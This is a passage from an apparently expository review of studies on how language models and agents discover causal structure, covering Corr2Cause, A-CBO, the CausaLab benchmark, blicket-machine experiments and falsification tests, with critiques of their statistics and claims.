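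Roy and Parbhoo review the early results in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026). In the original study, 17 language models did little better than chance. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 29.1 out of 100. A small model fine-tuned on about 200,000 examples scored 92.0, but fine-tuned models did much worse when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions. They had apparently learned patterns in the wording instead of a general method.

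Later work improved on the low scores from 2023 without more training. One group broke the problem into the steps of the PC algorithm, which raised scores for five models and made the models less sensitive to wording. Another group put the whole algorithm into one prompt and got strong results from models trained to reason at length, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The 2023 scores are therefore poor evidence of what language models can deduce today.

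### Is there a mathematical barrier?

Roy and Parbhoo nevertheless argue that the usual training methods face a fundamental limit. Their theorem is about kernel predictors, which give each input z a score s(z) = ⟨w, φ(z)⟩. Here φ(z) is a vector of fixed features, w is a vector of learned weights, and the brackets denote their inner product. The kernel measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of their features. Let B be the maximum length of w and κ the maximum length of φ(z). If the normalized similarity between a right answer z⁺ and a wrong answer z⁻ is at least 1 − δ, the theorem states that

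s(z⁺) − s(z⁻) ≤ Bκ√(2δ).

For example, if B = κ = 1 and δ = 0.02, the scores can differ by at most 0.2. Roy and Parbhoo argue that δ shrinks as graphs grow, because the right and wrong answers follow the same long list of correlations and differ in only a few words. The weights would have to grow without limit to keep the scores well apart.

The proof works only if the two feature vectors have the same length. If they point in the same direction but have lengths 1 and 0.5, then δ is 0 and the theorem implies that the scores are equal, but they can differ by 0.5.

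A more important restriction is that the theorem assumes fixed features. This is approximately true of some very wide networks, whose features hardly change during training (the lazy regime). Other networks learn new features, which can make two previously similar inputs easy to tell apart. Roy and Parbhoo acknowledge that leaving the lazy regime might remove the obstruction, so their theorem does not establish a limit on fine-tuning in general.

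The argument would also apply to any yes-or-no question about a long text, not just questions about causation, because the two possible answers share the text and differ by only a word or so. That includes the questions about single interventions that Roy and Parbhoo propose to get around the limit. They state that the answers to these questions remain easy to separate, but their proof relies on another upper bound on the difference between scores, which cannot show that the difference is large.

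Their main example contains further mistakes. They wrongly say that the chain V₁ → V₂ → V₃ and the fork V₁ ← V₂ → V₃ are not Markov equivalent. The two graphs are equivalent, as in the X, Y and Z example, and a figure in the same paper correctly labels them observationally equivalent. They also say that the graphs require opposite answers despite producing identical premises. Under the rules of Corr2Cause, identical premises always require the same answer to the same question, because the answer depends on every graph that fits the premises.

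### Asking a model instead of running the experiment

Roy and Parbhoo's proposed solution, Agentic Causal Bayesian Optimization (A-CBO), resembles the earlier methods for choosing informative experiments. A language model proposes up to eight graphs that might fit the premise. A separate program finds the intervention whose result would best distinguish between them, such as setting X and checking whether Z changes. The result is then predicted by the language model rather than observed in an experiment. The program queries the model three times and raises the probability of the graphs consistent with the majority answer.

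Suppose the three equivalent graphs on X, Y and Z each start with a probability of 1/3, and the model answers that setting X would change Z. If the program assumes that answers are right 90% of the time, the probability of X → Y → Z rises to 82%. But the model's prompt contains only the list of correlations, which is the same for all three graphs, so the model would be just as likely to give this answer if the true graph were X ← Y → Z. The program has therefore raised the probability without any new information about the system.

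Roy and Parbhoo argue that the model's answers can replace a physical experiment if they are right more than half the time. When the variables have meaningless names, the model cannot meet this condition on questions that separate equivalent graphs. If a system is equally likely to be the chain or the fork, the model will be right half the time on average about whether setting X changes Z, whatever answers it gives. If the variables were smoking and cancer, the model might reproduce the results of real studies, and its answers could then carry evidence about the world, but that evidence would come from studies other people had already done.

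On the Corr2Cause benchmark, A-CBO raised the F1 score of the language model GLM-5.1 from 34.2 to 93.2. The improvement may be real, because the answers follow from the premise, and considering several graphs one question at a time could help a model deduce them. But the comparison is uneven, because A-CBO may collect dozens of answers from the model, while the baseline collects one. Even a real improvement would be in deduction from the premise rather than in causal discovery by intervention.

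Roy and Parbhoo also built a larger test with 7 to 24 variables and report that A-CBO beats fine-tuning on it by a growing margin. But the correct answer to all 18,000 test questions is "no". The table shows their results alongside those of a program that always answers "no".

| Method | Average accuracy | 7–10 variables | 21–24 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 52.2% | 69.7% | 35.1% |
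| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 58.0% | 73.0% | 42.9% |
| A-CBO with GLM-5.1 | 86.0% | 91.4% | 79.8% |
| Always answering no | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A test without positive cases cannot distinguish a model that understands the graphs from one that tends to say no. The decline in the fine-tuned models is also hard to interpret, because the share of questions with the answer yes in the full dataset rises from 16% with 7 variables to 46% with 24. A model that had learned to say yes more often for larger graphs would do worse on this test as the graphs grew. The size of A-CBO's advantage is uncertain too, because another table in the paper gives its average accuracy as 83.2%.

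The theorem that A-CBO converges quickly gives little reassurance. With eight candidate graphs and answers that are right 90% of the time, it guarantees only a 20% chance of success after one question. One yes-or-no answer can't raise that chance much, since it only divides the eight graphs into two groups. The guarantee also assumes that the true graph is among the candidates.

The program that chooses the questions and updates the probabilities would still be useful if somebody set X in the real system and measured Z. The results would depend on which graph was true, so the same calculation could distinguish the chain from the fork.

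## CausaLab: correct predictions from the wrong causal graph

In CausaLab, an agent that asks for an experiment gets a measurement from a simulated system, not a language model's guess at the result. The agent uses its measurements to predict a number and propose a causal graph, which Yang and colleagues score separately. The two scores often differ. In one set of tests, the strongest model predicted the number correctly in 92% of tasks but found less than a third of the arrows in the graph.

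### One episode

At the start of each episode, a program draws a random causal graph on three to seven variables. One variable is the resonance frequency of a crystal, and the others are properties such as temperature, radiation and conductivity. In the main version of the test, every variable X follows a linear equation:

X = b + Σ w_p · p, summing over the direct causes p of X.

Here b is a baseline and w_p is the weight on the arrow from p to X.

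The agent receives records of a few earlier crystals, along with one crystal it can manipulate and a second for use in a reactor. It sees every property of the second crystal except the frequency, which it has to predict. All the crystals share the same graph, weights and frequency baseline, but the baselines of the other properties vary from crystal to crystal. The equations contain no noise, so the correct equation for the frequency gives its exact value.

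For example, suppose there are only three variables, with these equations:

temperature = t + 2 × radiation

frequency = 100 + radiation + 3 × temperature

The baseline t differs between crystals. The agent might see these values:

| Crystal | Radiation | Temperature | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record 1 | 10 | 40 | 230 |
| Record 2 | 20 | 50 | 270 |
| Record 3 | 30 | 90 | 400 |
| Reactor crystal | 15 | 70 | ? |

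On the first crystal, the agent can change one property at a time, but never the frequency. These are shift interventions, so entering 50 for the temperature sets t to 50, and a crystal with a radiation of 10 will have a temperature of 70. The agent then sees the new values of all the variables. If it raises the radiation by 10 and the temperature rises by 20, it learns that radiation affects temperature.

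The standard budget for k variables is 2 records and 4(k − 1) interventions, so 12 interventions for four variables and 24 for seven. This is generous because, without noise, a single intervention on each of the k − 1 properties reveals its total effect on every other variable. The agent could then calculate the direct effects from these total effects, as Han and colleagues did for genes.

At each step, the agent records its notes, its measurements so far, its current hypothesis and its next planned experiment. The hypothesis has a fixed format, with a list of arrows, an equation for the frequency and the equation's coefficients. A program compares the hypothesis with the hidden model and calculates edge F1 for the whole graph and for just the arrows into the frequency. Task accuracy is the share of episodes in which the agent gives the right frequency for the reactor crystal.

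### What CausaLab takes from DiscoveryWorld

Much of this setting comes from an earlier test for agents, *DISCOVERYWORLD* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024), a simulated world with 120 scientific tasks on eight themes. In the Reactor Lab theme, the agent has some "quantum crystals" with known resonance frequencies and others with unknown ones. It measures them with several instruments, works out which property determines the frequency, fits a linear or quadratic equation, and tunes a reactor to the unknown crystals.

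CausaLab keeps the crystals, the reactor, the two kinds of equation and the underlying software from Reactor Lab. In their code release, Yang and colleagues call it the "Reactor Lab causal discovery benchmark". They added the random graph that connects the properties, the device for changing them, and the scoring of hypotheses. But the agent's final task is still the original one, which Jansen and colleagues designed as a regression exercise.

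In 2024, three agents based on GPT-4o completed none of the Reactor Lab tasks, while human scientists completed 60% of those at normal difficulty and 33% of the hardest ones. In *EvoBelief*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested the newer GPT-5.4 at the same two levels, and three existing agent designs completed none of the tasks. Their own design, which proposes competing laws and tests the best one on a crystal it has not yet used, completed 10 of 12 normal tasks and 7 of 12 hard ones.

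The zeros do not necessarily mean that GPT-5.4 is bad at regression, because an agent in DiscoveryWorld also has to find the instruments, carry crystals around and take every measurement itself. CausaLab supplies its records in a ready-made list.

### Results with and without experiments

Yang and colleagues varied the number of records and interventions to see how each affected the results. The table shows results for GPT-5.2-high, the strongest model they tested. Each row covers up to 50 graphs, with one run per graph.

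| Variables | Records | Interventions allowed | Task accuracy | Edge F1 | F1 for arrows into frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 0.648 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 100% | 0.648 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 96% | 0.958 | 0.990 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 96% | 0.960 | 0.992 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 100% | 0.317 | 0.323 |
| 4 | 0 | 12 | 98% | 0.222 | 0.240 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 90% | 0.469 | 1.000 |
| 6 | 20 | 0 | 92% | 0.471 | 1.000 |
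| 6 | 5 | 5 | 74% | 0.793 | 0.957 |
| 6 | 5 | 20 | 80% | 0.799 | 0.957 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 68% | 0.305 | 0.386 |
| 6 | 0 | 20 | 82% | 0.311 | 0.379 |

With records alone, the agent almost always predicted the frequency correctly, but its graphs scored poorly, mainly because they were incomplete. Nearly every arrow it proposed was correct, but it found only 49% of the true arrows with four variables and 32% with six. These shares did not change with the number of records, and the agent found all the arrows into the frequency, so it probably listed only those.

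An edge F1 of 0.65 or 0.47 is also about what a program could score while ignoring the data. If it drew an arrow from every property to the frequency and connected all the properties to one another in a random order, it would score about 0.64 on four variables and 0.49 on six, given the average number of arrows in these graphs. However, its graph would contain many false arrows, while the agent's contained almost none.

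With four variables, three interventions raised edge F1 from 0.648 to 0.958. Theory requires exactly three here, because there are three properties to manipulate, and allowing 12 made almost no difference. With six variables, five interventions raised the score from 0.469 to 0.793, and allowing more hardly helped. The remaining errors therefore seem to come from how the agent chose and interpreted its experiments, not from having too few of them.

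Interventions did not improve the predictions. With six variables, accuracy fell from 90% to 74% when the agent could run five interventions, a difference of about two standard errors if the runs are independent. This is possibly because an agent that experiments can mistake an indirect effect for a direct one. In the radiation and temperature example, raising the radiation by 10 raises the frequency by 70, because the temperature rises too. An agent that overlooked the temperature would give radiation a weight of 7 in the frequency equation instead of 1. The score for arrows into the frequency fell slightly, from 1.000 to 0.957, which fits this explanation.

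In the rows without records, the agent predicted the frequency with 98% to 100% accuracy on four variables, yet the equations in its hypotheses were mostly wrong or missing. Yang and colleagues describe intervention without records as weak on both measures, which does not match that accuracy, and they do not explain the gap.

With three interventions, precision, recall and the scores for the frequency equation are all close to a third. A possible explanation is that about a third of the runs ended with a nearly perfect hypothesis on record and the rest with no usable one. If so, we can infer little from these rows about what the agent had worked out, and they are poor evidence that an agent needs records before it can learn from experiments.

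### Why records are enough for the prediction

In the example, the three records give three equations for the baseline b of the frequency and the weights r on radiation and s on temperature:

b + 10r + 40s = 230

b + 20r + 50s = 270

b + 30r + 90s = 400

The solution is b = 100, r = 1 and s = 3, so the reactor crystal's frequency is 100 + 15 + 210 = 325. The calculation does not use the arrow between radiation and temperature, so the answer would be 325 whether radiation affected temperature, temperature affected radiation, or neither affected the other.

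The same is true of the main version of CausaLab in general. The agent can see all the causes of the frequency, the frequency affects nothing else, and nobody manipulates the reactor crystal after the agent reads its properties, so predicting the frequency is an ordinary regression problem. With enough records, the regression also finds the true weights on the arrows into the frequency, which is why the agent could score 1.000 on those arrows without running an experiment.

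Yang and colleagues point out that the reactor crystal's properties differ from those of the recorded crystals, and conclude that the agent must infer a mechanism that carries over to a new case. The agent does need the right equation for the frequency, but regression can supply it. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) explains that when X causes Y without a confounder, a change in the distribution of X gives no reason to expect a change in how X produces Y. A regression of an effect on its causes can therefore still work when the causes take unusual values. Predicting a cause from its effect is less reliable, because that relationship depends on how common each value of the cause is.

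The actual tasks are harder than the example in one respect, because with four variables the frequency equation can have four unknowns, and three records give only three equations. GPT-5.2-high still got every coefficient right, so it must have used some other restriction. Restricting the coefficients to whole numbers would narrow the possibilities a great deal, and all the sample equations in the agent's instructions have whole-number coefficients.

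The missing arrows would lower task accuracy if CausaLab required the agent to predict how a change affects the frequency. An agent that knew only the equation for the frequency would expect a rise of 10 in the reactor crystal's radiation to raise the frequency by 10, when it would actually rise by 70. The task doesn't require such predictions, so only the graph score measures causal discovery.

An agent that reasons well can still get a low graph score when it has only records. Radiation and temperature may be correlated in the records, but a handful of records can rarely settle which affects the other. Under the instructions, an agent without interventions should state what remains ambiguous, but the hypothesis format allows only arrows. The agent can't record a connection of unknown direction, so leaving out the arrow is sensible. The instructions also forbid fitting a curve to the data,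 although an agent without interventions has no other way to find the coefficients.

### Harder versions of the test

Yang and colleagues also changed the hidden model in three ways and tested GPT-5-mini, a weaker model, on four-variable graphs with each change. On the unchanged version, its accuracy was 48% and its edge F1 was 0.793.

In the quadratic version, each direct cause p contributes u·p² + w·p to its effect, with separate weights u and w. Accuracy fell to 24%, and the score for the coefficients in the frequency equation fell from 0.589 to 0.251. For a frequency with three causes, the agent now has to fit seven unknowns instead of four, and an effect measured at one temperature no longer holds at another.

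Yang and colleagues conclude, roughly correctly, that the agent no longer recovers the equation but still recovers the graph. According to the project's web page, *Can an LLM agent discover a causal law*, edge F1 rose, but in the paper it fell to 0.736. A larger share of the agent's proposed arrows were correct than before, but it found fewer of the true ones.

Another version adds a hidden disturbance that changes at random after every intervention and shifts some of the variables. When the disturbance affected only properties other than the frequency, accuracy stayed between 40% and 54%, while edge F1 fell to between 0.61 and 0.70. When it could also affect the frequency, accuracy fell to between 26% and 40%.

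This pattern follows from the regression argument. If the disturbance raises a crystal's temperature, the agent sees the new temperature, and the equation for the frequency still holds exactly. But an agent that has just changed the radiation may wrongly conclude that the radiation caused the rise in temperature, and add a false arrow to its graph. If the disturbance acts on the frequency itself, the equation no longer fits the measurements exactly, and the predictions become less accurate too.

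The remaining version allows the frequency to affect other properties. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 48% to 56% on four variables and from 24% to 36% on six, while its edge F1 fell from 0.793 to 0.606 on four and from 0.628 to 0.387 on six. Yang and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the frequency having fewer causes to fit. With 50 tasks, accuracy gains of this size could also be chance, but edge F1 fell by much more.

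In a noisier system, regression might have failed, because it would also have given some weight to variables that the frequency affects, as the regression for Y gave weight to Z in the X → Y → Z example. Changing one of those variables would then have changed the prediction but not the frequency.

*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) deals with this problem by looking for a subset of predictors whose relationship to the target stays the same in every setting. If there are no hidden causes and nobody intervenes on the target, its direct causes are such a subset. In CausaLab, the direct causes determine the frequency exactly, so adding the frequency's effects to a regression on those causes doesn't improve its predictions.

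### Larger graphs and other models

The next table gives task accuracy and edge F1 with the standard budget. Qwen3.5 is an open-weight model, tested here in the version that reasons at length before answering.

| Variables | GPT-5.2-high | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100%, 1.000 | 90%, 0.889 | 96%, 0.796 |
| 4 | 94%, 0.963 | 48%, 0.793 | 52%, 0.599 |
| 5 | 92%, 0.913 | 18%, 0.697 | 36%, 0.578 |
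| 6 | 80%, 0.838 | 24%, 0.628 | 34%, 0.475 |
| 7 | 64%, 0.745 | 16%, 0.519 | 36%, 0.388 |

On seven variables, Qwen3.5 predicted the frequency correctly more than twice as often as GPT-5-mini but found a worse graph. Someone choosing a model to plan interventions could pick the wrong one by looking only at prediction accuracy. Even GPT-5.2-high had a structural Hamming distance of 4.8 on these graphs, which have about ten arrows on average.

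Some of GPT-5-mini's failures were arithmetic errors. With six variables, the frequency equation has at most six unknowns, so 20 records should be more than enough for a standard regression program to find them all. GPT-5-mini predicted the frequency correctly in only 14% of those tasks, while GPT-5.2-high did so in 92%. The agents could act only through the game, so they had to do the calculations in text.

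Companies have released stronger models since these tests, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) was comparing by September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, so that model can probably solve small systems of linear equations easily. The accuracy figures for larger graphs and the graph scores in runs with interventions may therefore be out of date. The graph scores with records alone are less likely to change much, because even a better model cannot infer an arrow's direction from data that do not determine it.

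### Unused experiments and a final check

In the four- and five-variable tasks, GPT-5-mini left about half of its interventions unused in both successful and failed runs, so the number of experiments does not explain the difference between them. Yang and colleagues argue that agents often fail because they stop too early, but half of the budget on four variables is six interventions, twice as many as an agent needs if it spreads them over all three properties.

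A larger intervention budget did not help much either. In separate tests with three records, GPT-5-mini had an accuracy of 62% and an edge F1 of 0.723 with up to three interventions, and 58% and 0.730 with up to 24.

Yang and colleagues also used interventional equivalence classes to count how many graphs remained possible after each agent's own experiments. On four variables, an average of 4.5 graphs remained for GPT-5-mini and 3.6 for GPT-5.2-high. This is better evidence that the agents' experiments didn't rule out every alternative, but the count probably overstates the ambiguity. On three variables, an average of 1.5 graphs remained for GPT-5.2-high, yet it proposed the true graph every time. Equivalence classes depend only on which variables are independent or respond to an intervention. An agent in CausaLab can also use the exact measurements to rule out graphs, since an equation without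 noise has to fit all of them perfectly.

Failed agents often submitted hypotheses that contradicted their own measurements, which is the clearest sign of carelessness. *Can an LLM agent discover a causal law* reports that the final hypothesis matched the collected data 90.8% of the time in successful runs and 45.6% in failed ones. Some difference is inevitable because a wrong equation usually doesn't fit the data, but the mismatch also means that many failed agents already had the evidence to detect their mistake.

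Yang and colleagues therefore had the agent check its hypothesis against its data before submitting. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on tasks with four variables rose from 48% to 60%. That is six more correct answers out of 50 tasks, each run once, or about 1.2 standard errors if the runs are treated as independent. The check takes little extra work and may well help, but a gain this size could easily be chance.

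Yang and colleagues report the benefit only for accuracy. It is probably smaller for the graph, because the hypothesis contains coefficients only for the frequency equation, and the agent can check no other numbers. An agent with the right equation could pass this check even if its graph lacked the arrow between radiation and temperature.

### Supplied experiments

In another test, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the results of a sequence of experiments selected to leave few graphs possible, instead of letting it choose its own interventions. On four variables, accuracy rose from 48% to 90%, but edge F1 fell from 0.793 to 0.728. On six variables, accuracy rose from 24% to 44%, and edge F1 fell from 0.628 to 0.574.

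Yang and colleagues conclude that supplied experiments help the agent fit the frequency equation but cannot replace experiments it chooses itself. The project's web page goes further and places discovery "in the choosing, not just the data." An experiment's result contains the same information about the graph whoever chose the experiment, so if choosing helps, it must do so by changing how the agent uses the results. For example, an agent that picks an experiment to test a particular arrow may be more likely to revise that arrow afterwards.

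The graph scores may also be lower because the agent did not update its written hypotheses to match its calculations. On four variables, the score for arrows into the frequency fell from 0.812 to 0.743, even though the agent now predicted the frequency correctly nine times out of ten. Outdated hypotheses are a more likely explanation for this than a worse idea of what determines the frequency. An agent that receives all the results together has fewer occasions to update its hypothesis than one that runs its own experiments and updates after each.

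The test also changed two things at once, because the supplied experiments differed from the ones GPT-5-mini would have chosen. A cleaner comparison would give one agent the exact experiments another had chosen, as researchers have done with a simpler puzzle called the blicket machine.

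## The blicket machine: choosing experiments or being handed the results

The developmental psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the blicket machine in 2000 to study how children learn about causes. A learner puts objects on the machine. Some of them, called blickets, can make it light up, and the others have no effect. Under the "any" rule, one blicket is enough to light the machine, while the "all" rule requires every blicket to be on it. The learner has to find out which objects are blickets and which rule applies.

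Every test is an intervention, because the learner decides what goes on the machine. The standard version has no noise or hidden causes, and it doesn't require the arithmetic that CausaLab does. The learner only has to choose tests and draw conclusions from them. Researchers can study these two skills separately by giving one learner the results of tests that another chose.

### Information gain in bits

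Suppose the learner knows that two of four objects are blickets. There are six possible pairs and two possible rules, which makes 12 hypotheses. If a test cuts the number of equally likely hypotheses from N to M, the learner gains log₂(N/M) bits of information, so halving the number gives one bit.

If the learner tests object 1 alone, the machine lights up only if the rule is "any" and object 1 is a blicket. Three of the twelve hypotheses meet this condition, so a light would give the learner 2 bits of information. If the machine stays dark, nine hypotheses remain and the learner gains only 0.415 bits. The expected gain is 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 0.415 = 0.81 bits.

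Testing objects 1 and 2 together is better. Under the "any" rule, the machine lights up in five hypotheses, all except the one in which the blickets are 3 and 4. Under the "all" rule, it lights up only if the blickets are 1 and 2, which adds one more. Six hypotheses therefore remain whether or not the machine lights up, so the test provides 1 bit of information.

| Objects tested | Hypotheses left if it lights up | Hypotheses left if it stays dark | Expected gain |
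|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 0.81 bits |
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 6 | 1 bit |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 9 | 3 | 0.81 bits |
| All four | 12 | 0 | 0 bits |

A test with two possible results gives at most 1 bit of information on average, so testing a pair is the best first choice. A second well-chosen test reduces six hypotheses to three, and two more tests are always enough to find the right one.

A learner who starts with no preference between the two rules and considers every possible test should find them equally hard. The learner can find the blickets quickly under the "any" rule by adding one object at a time to an empty machine, and just as quickly under the "all" rule by removing one object at a time from a full machine. If the machine goes dark when the learner removes object 1 from the full machine, then object 1 is a blicket and the rule must be "all".

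### People who chose their tests and people who watched

In practice, adults find the "all" rule harder. In earlier studies, adults often missed it after an experimenter showed them a fixed series of tests, and preschool children sometimes did better. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adults would improve if they ran the tests themselves.

The experiment included 306 adults in three groups of 102, with half of each group facing each rule. Explorers could test any combination of four objects and stop whenever they liked. Each observer watched the tests and results of one explorer. Each proposer suggested tests but received the results of an explorer's tests instead. The table shows the share of correct answers under the "all" rule.

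| Group | Found the exact set of blickets | Chose the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Explorers | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Observers | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Proposers | 0.12 | 0.57 |

The observers had the same evidence about the machine as the explorers, yet found the blickets much less often. With 51 people in each group, that difference is about 2.5 standard errors. The difference in choosing the rule is only about 1.5 standard errors and could be due to chance. Under the "any" rule, all three groups generally did better, and the explorers still did best.

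The proposers' score of 0.12 is harder to interpret. Guessing at random whether each object was a blicket would give the exact set one time in 16, or about 0.06, which is not far below their score. But if the proposers took the results as answers to their own proposals, some of their evidence was false. A person who proposed objects 3 and 4 might have seen the machine light up because somebody else had tested 1 and 2. The low score is therefore weak evidence that planning a test doesn't help people who can't control which test is run.

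Explorers who solved the "all" problem ran 11.2 tests on average, compared with 9.6 for explorers overall. Those who failed therefore ran only about six, and many of them may have stopped too early. Stopping early doesn't explain the gap between explorers and observers, though, because each observer saw as many tests as the explorer they were paired with.

### Six language models on the same machine

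Samiei and colleagues also had six language models explore the machine, with 24 runs for each rule. A run counted as a success only if the model found both the rule and the exact set of blickets.

| Learner | Successes, "any" rule | Successes, "all" rule | Tests per successful "all" run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 13.8 |
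| DeepSeek-reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 12.0 |
| Adult explorers | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 | 11.2 |

All six models did worse under the "all" rule, as the adults did. GPT-5 still solved 92% of those problems, compared with 67% for the adults. No model could have beaten the "top human" explorers on accuracy, because those people were selected for having answered everything correctly. Samiei and colleagues nonetheless emphasize that even strong models generally remained below them.

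None of the learners was very efficient. Four objects allow only 16 combinations, including the empty machine, and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran almost that many tests. Samiei and colleagues count 32 hypotheses because they allow any number of blickets, but some of these are duplicates, since the two rules are the same when there is only one blicket. Even without the duplicates, an ideal experimenter would need at least five tests in the worst case.

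The paper's introduction states that language models "do not consistently gain from choosing their own interventions". The experiment cannot support this, because every model chose its own tests and none was given the results of another learner's tests. The results show only that some models fail even when they can choose. To find out whether choosing helps, researchers have to compare how a model does when it chooses its tests with how it does when it is handed the same results.

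### The same data for a learner who did not choose them

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with GPT-4o in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* The model had to work out what was inside three kinds of black box, which are systems that show only their inputs and outputs. The first kind was a short program that turned a list of numbers into a single number. The second was a rule for strings of letters, such as a run of As followed by the same number of Bs. The third was an economics equation that determined which of two baskets of goods a consumer would prefer, and GPT-4o had to estimate its parameters.

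With random observations alone, GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten examples, while a Bayesian program kept improving up to 100. When GPT-4o could make up to 50 rounds of its own queries after ten observations, it improved on all three kinds of black box. Geng and colleagues then gave the same queries and answers to a fresh run of GPT-4o as a finished record. The fresh run did worse on all three kinds than the run that had chosen the queries.

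The Bayesian program did not consistently benefit from the queries, so they were not simply better data. They also transferred poorly to another model, as Llama-3.3-70B did about as well with GPT-4o's queries as with random observations, or slightly better, but always worse than with its own queries.

These results are more direct evidence than CausaLab's control, in which the supplied experiments differed from those the agent would have chosen. But while choosing its queries, GPT-4o also periodically analyzed the data and wrote down its current hypothesis, and the fresh run did not receive those notes. The notes probably matter, because when Geng and colleagues let the model analyze the data before querying, it scored 50.8 on programs and 34.7 on strings, up from 43.4 and 24.1 without analysis. A stricter test would reveal the supplied answers a few at a time and ask the second run to state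 a hypothesis at the same points.

Real learners consider only a few hypotheses at a time, and a test that distinguishes between one person's hypotheses may not distinguish between another's. It can therefore matter who chooses the tests, although it would not matter to an ideal learner who kept track of every hypothesis.

For example, suppose the machine has lit up with objects 1 and 2 on it. The explorer knows that these are the blickets but not whether the rule is "any" or "all", and so tests object 1 alone. The machine stays dark, so the rule must be "all", and the explorer gains 1 bit of information. An observer who believes that the rule is "any", and that the blickets are either 2 and 3 or 2 and 4, learns nothing, because the machine would stay dark in either case. Someone who had tracked all six hypotheses left after the first test would now have three left, regardless of who chose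 the second test.

Markant and Gureckis (2014), in *Is it better to select or to receive?*, call this a hypothesis-dependent sampling bias. They argue that it can make self-chosen data more useful than data chosen by another person, even when attention and motivation are the same. Observers are also at a disadvantage because they may not know why the explorer ran a test. Sobel and Kushnir (2006), in *The importance of decision making in causal learning from interventions*, found that people learned causal structures better from their own interventions than from another person's or from ones they were told to carry out. The disadvantage was smaller when they could more easily see the reasoning behind the choices. Agents that share experiments might therefore do better if they also shared the hypotheses each experiment was meant to distinguish, although neither study tested this with language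 models.

Well-chosen data can still help a learner who did not choose them. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave language models records of tests on the blicket machine. The tests were chosen by GPT-4o, at random, or by a program that maximized information gain. The program's tests improved every model's answers under the "all" rule, but most models fell well short of perfect. Their errors therefore came both from choosing poor tests and from misinterpreting the results.

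### Expecting the "any" rule

GX-Chen and colleagues trace much of this to a bias towards the "any" rule. They describe the bias as a skewed prior, meaning that a model gives this rule too much probability before seeing evidence. The bias appeared across model families and sizes and under several prompting methods, and performance fell further with more objects. The models' conclusions resembled those of adults rather than children, and the researchers suggest that models inherit the bias from human writing.

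A skewed prior also affects which test seems best. Suppose a learner gives the "any" rule a probability of 90% in the four-object problem. The expected gain is 0.99 bits from testing object 1 alone and 0.78 from testing objects 1 and 2 together, so the learner should start with single objects. If the rule is actually "all", every single-object test leaves the machine dark. After three of them, the learner can rule out "any", but all six pairs are still possible. One test of objects 1 and 2 together would also have reduced the 12 hypotheses to six.

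In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave 85 four- and five-year-olds a virtual machine with three objects. On average, the children lit it up in less than 25 seconds and then kept playing for another two or three minutes. They often repeated a combination, sometimes adding the objects in a different order. Repeating a test gains nothing if the "any" and "all" rules are the only hypotheses, and the children did not behave like a program that maximized information about those rules. But repetition makes sense for somebody who suspects that the order matters or that the machine is unreliable.

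To reduce the language model's bias, GX-Chen and colleagues asked it for many hypotheses, discarded duplicates and treated the rest as equally likely. They then told the model to choose actions that would eliminate as many hypotheses as possible, and updated the list after each observation. When the initial list was long enough, the model did as well under the "all" rule as under the "any" rule, even with eight objects.

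### Testing a guess where it could fail

A learner can also waste tests by trying only cases that fit its current guess. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason studied this by telling people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. Many guessed something like "even numbers in increasing order" and tried examples such as 8, 10, 12, which fit the hidden rule as well as their guess. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have refuted the guess, because those numbers fit the rule but aren't all even.

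*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language-model setups on a version of this game, counting the same model with and without extended reasoning as two. Each setup had 45 turns to propose a triple and guess the rule. All mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess, and those that did so more tended to find the rule less often. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) likewise found that a high share of such triples strongly predicted failure.

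Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that had helped people. One told the model to construct a triple opposite to its previous one in some respect. The other told it to find two complementary rules instead of one. In the six setups with extended reasoning, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56%. In the other five, the first instruction helped slightly and the second lowered the average.

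The opposites instruction also helped with a version of the blicket machine. When Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, used extended reasoning, the instruction raised its success rate from 57% to 86%, although other models gained much less. Models fine-tuned on number-game tests chosen under this instruction also improved on the blicket machine, so imitation can teach some of this skill, as it did for the agents of Lampinen and colleagues. But the scoring was lenient, because a model succeeded if any of its guesses was right, even if it later gave a different answer.

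A test that fits the current guess can still be useful. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge an older objection to their measure, that such a test can refute a guess broader than the truth. They reply that the hidden rules in the number game are generally broad, but this defence does not carry over to the "all" rule. If the guess is "any of 1 and 2" and the truth is "all of 1 and 2", a learner should test object 1 alone. The test counts as confirmatory because the guess predicts a light, but the machine stays dark, which refutes the guess. Information gain is a better measure because it accounts for what each alternative predicts.

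### When the rule changes

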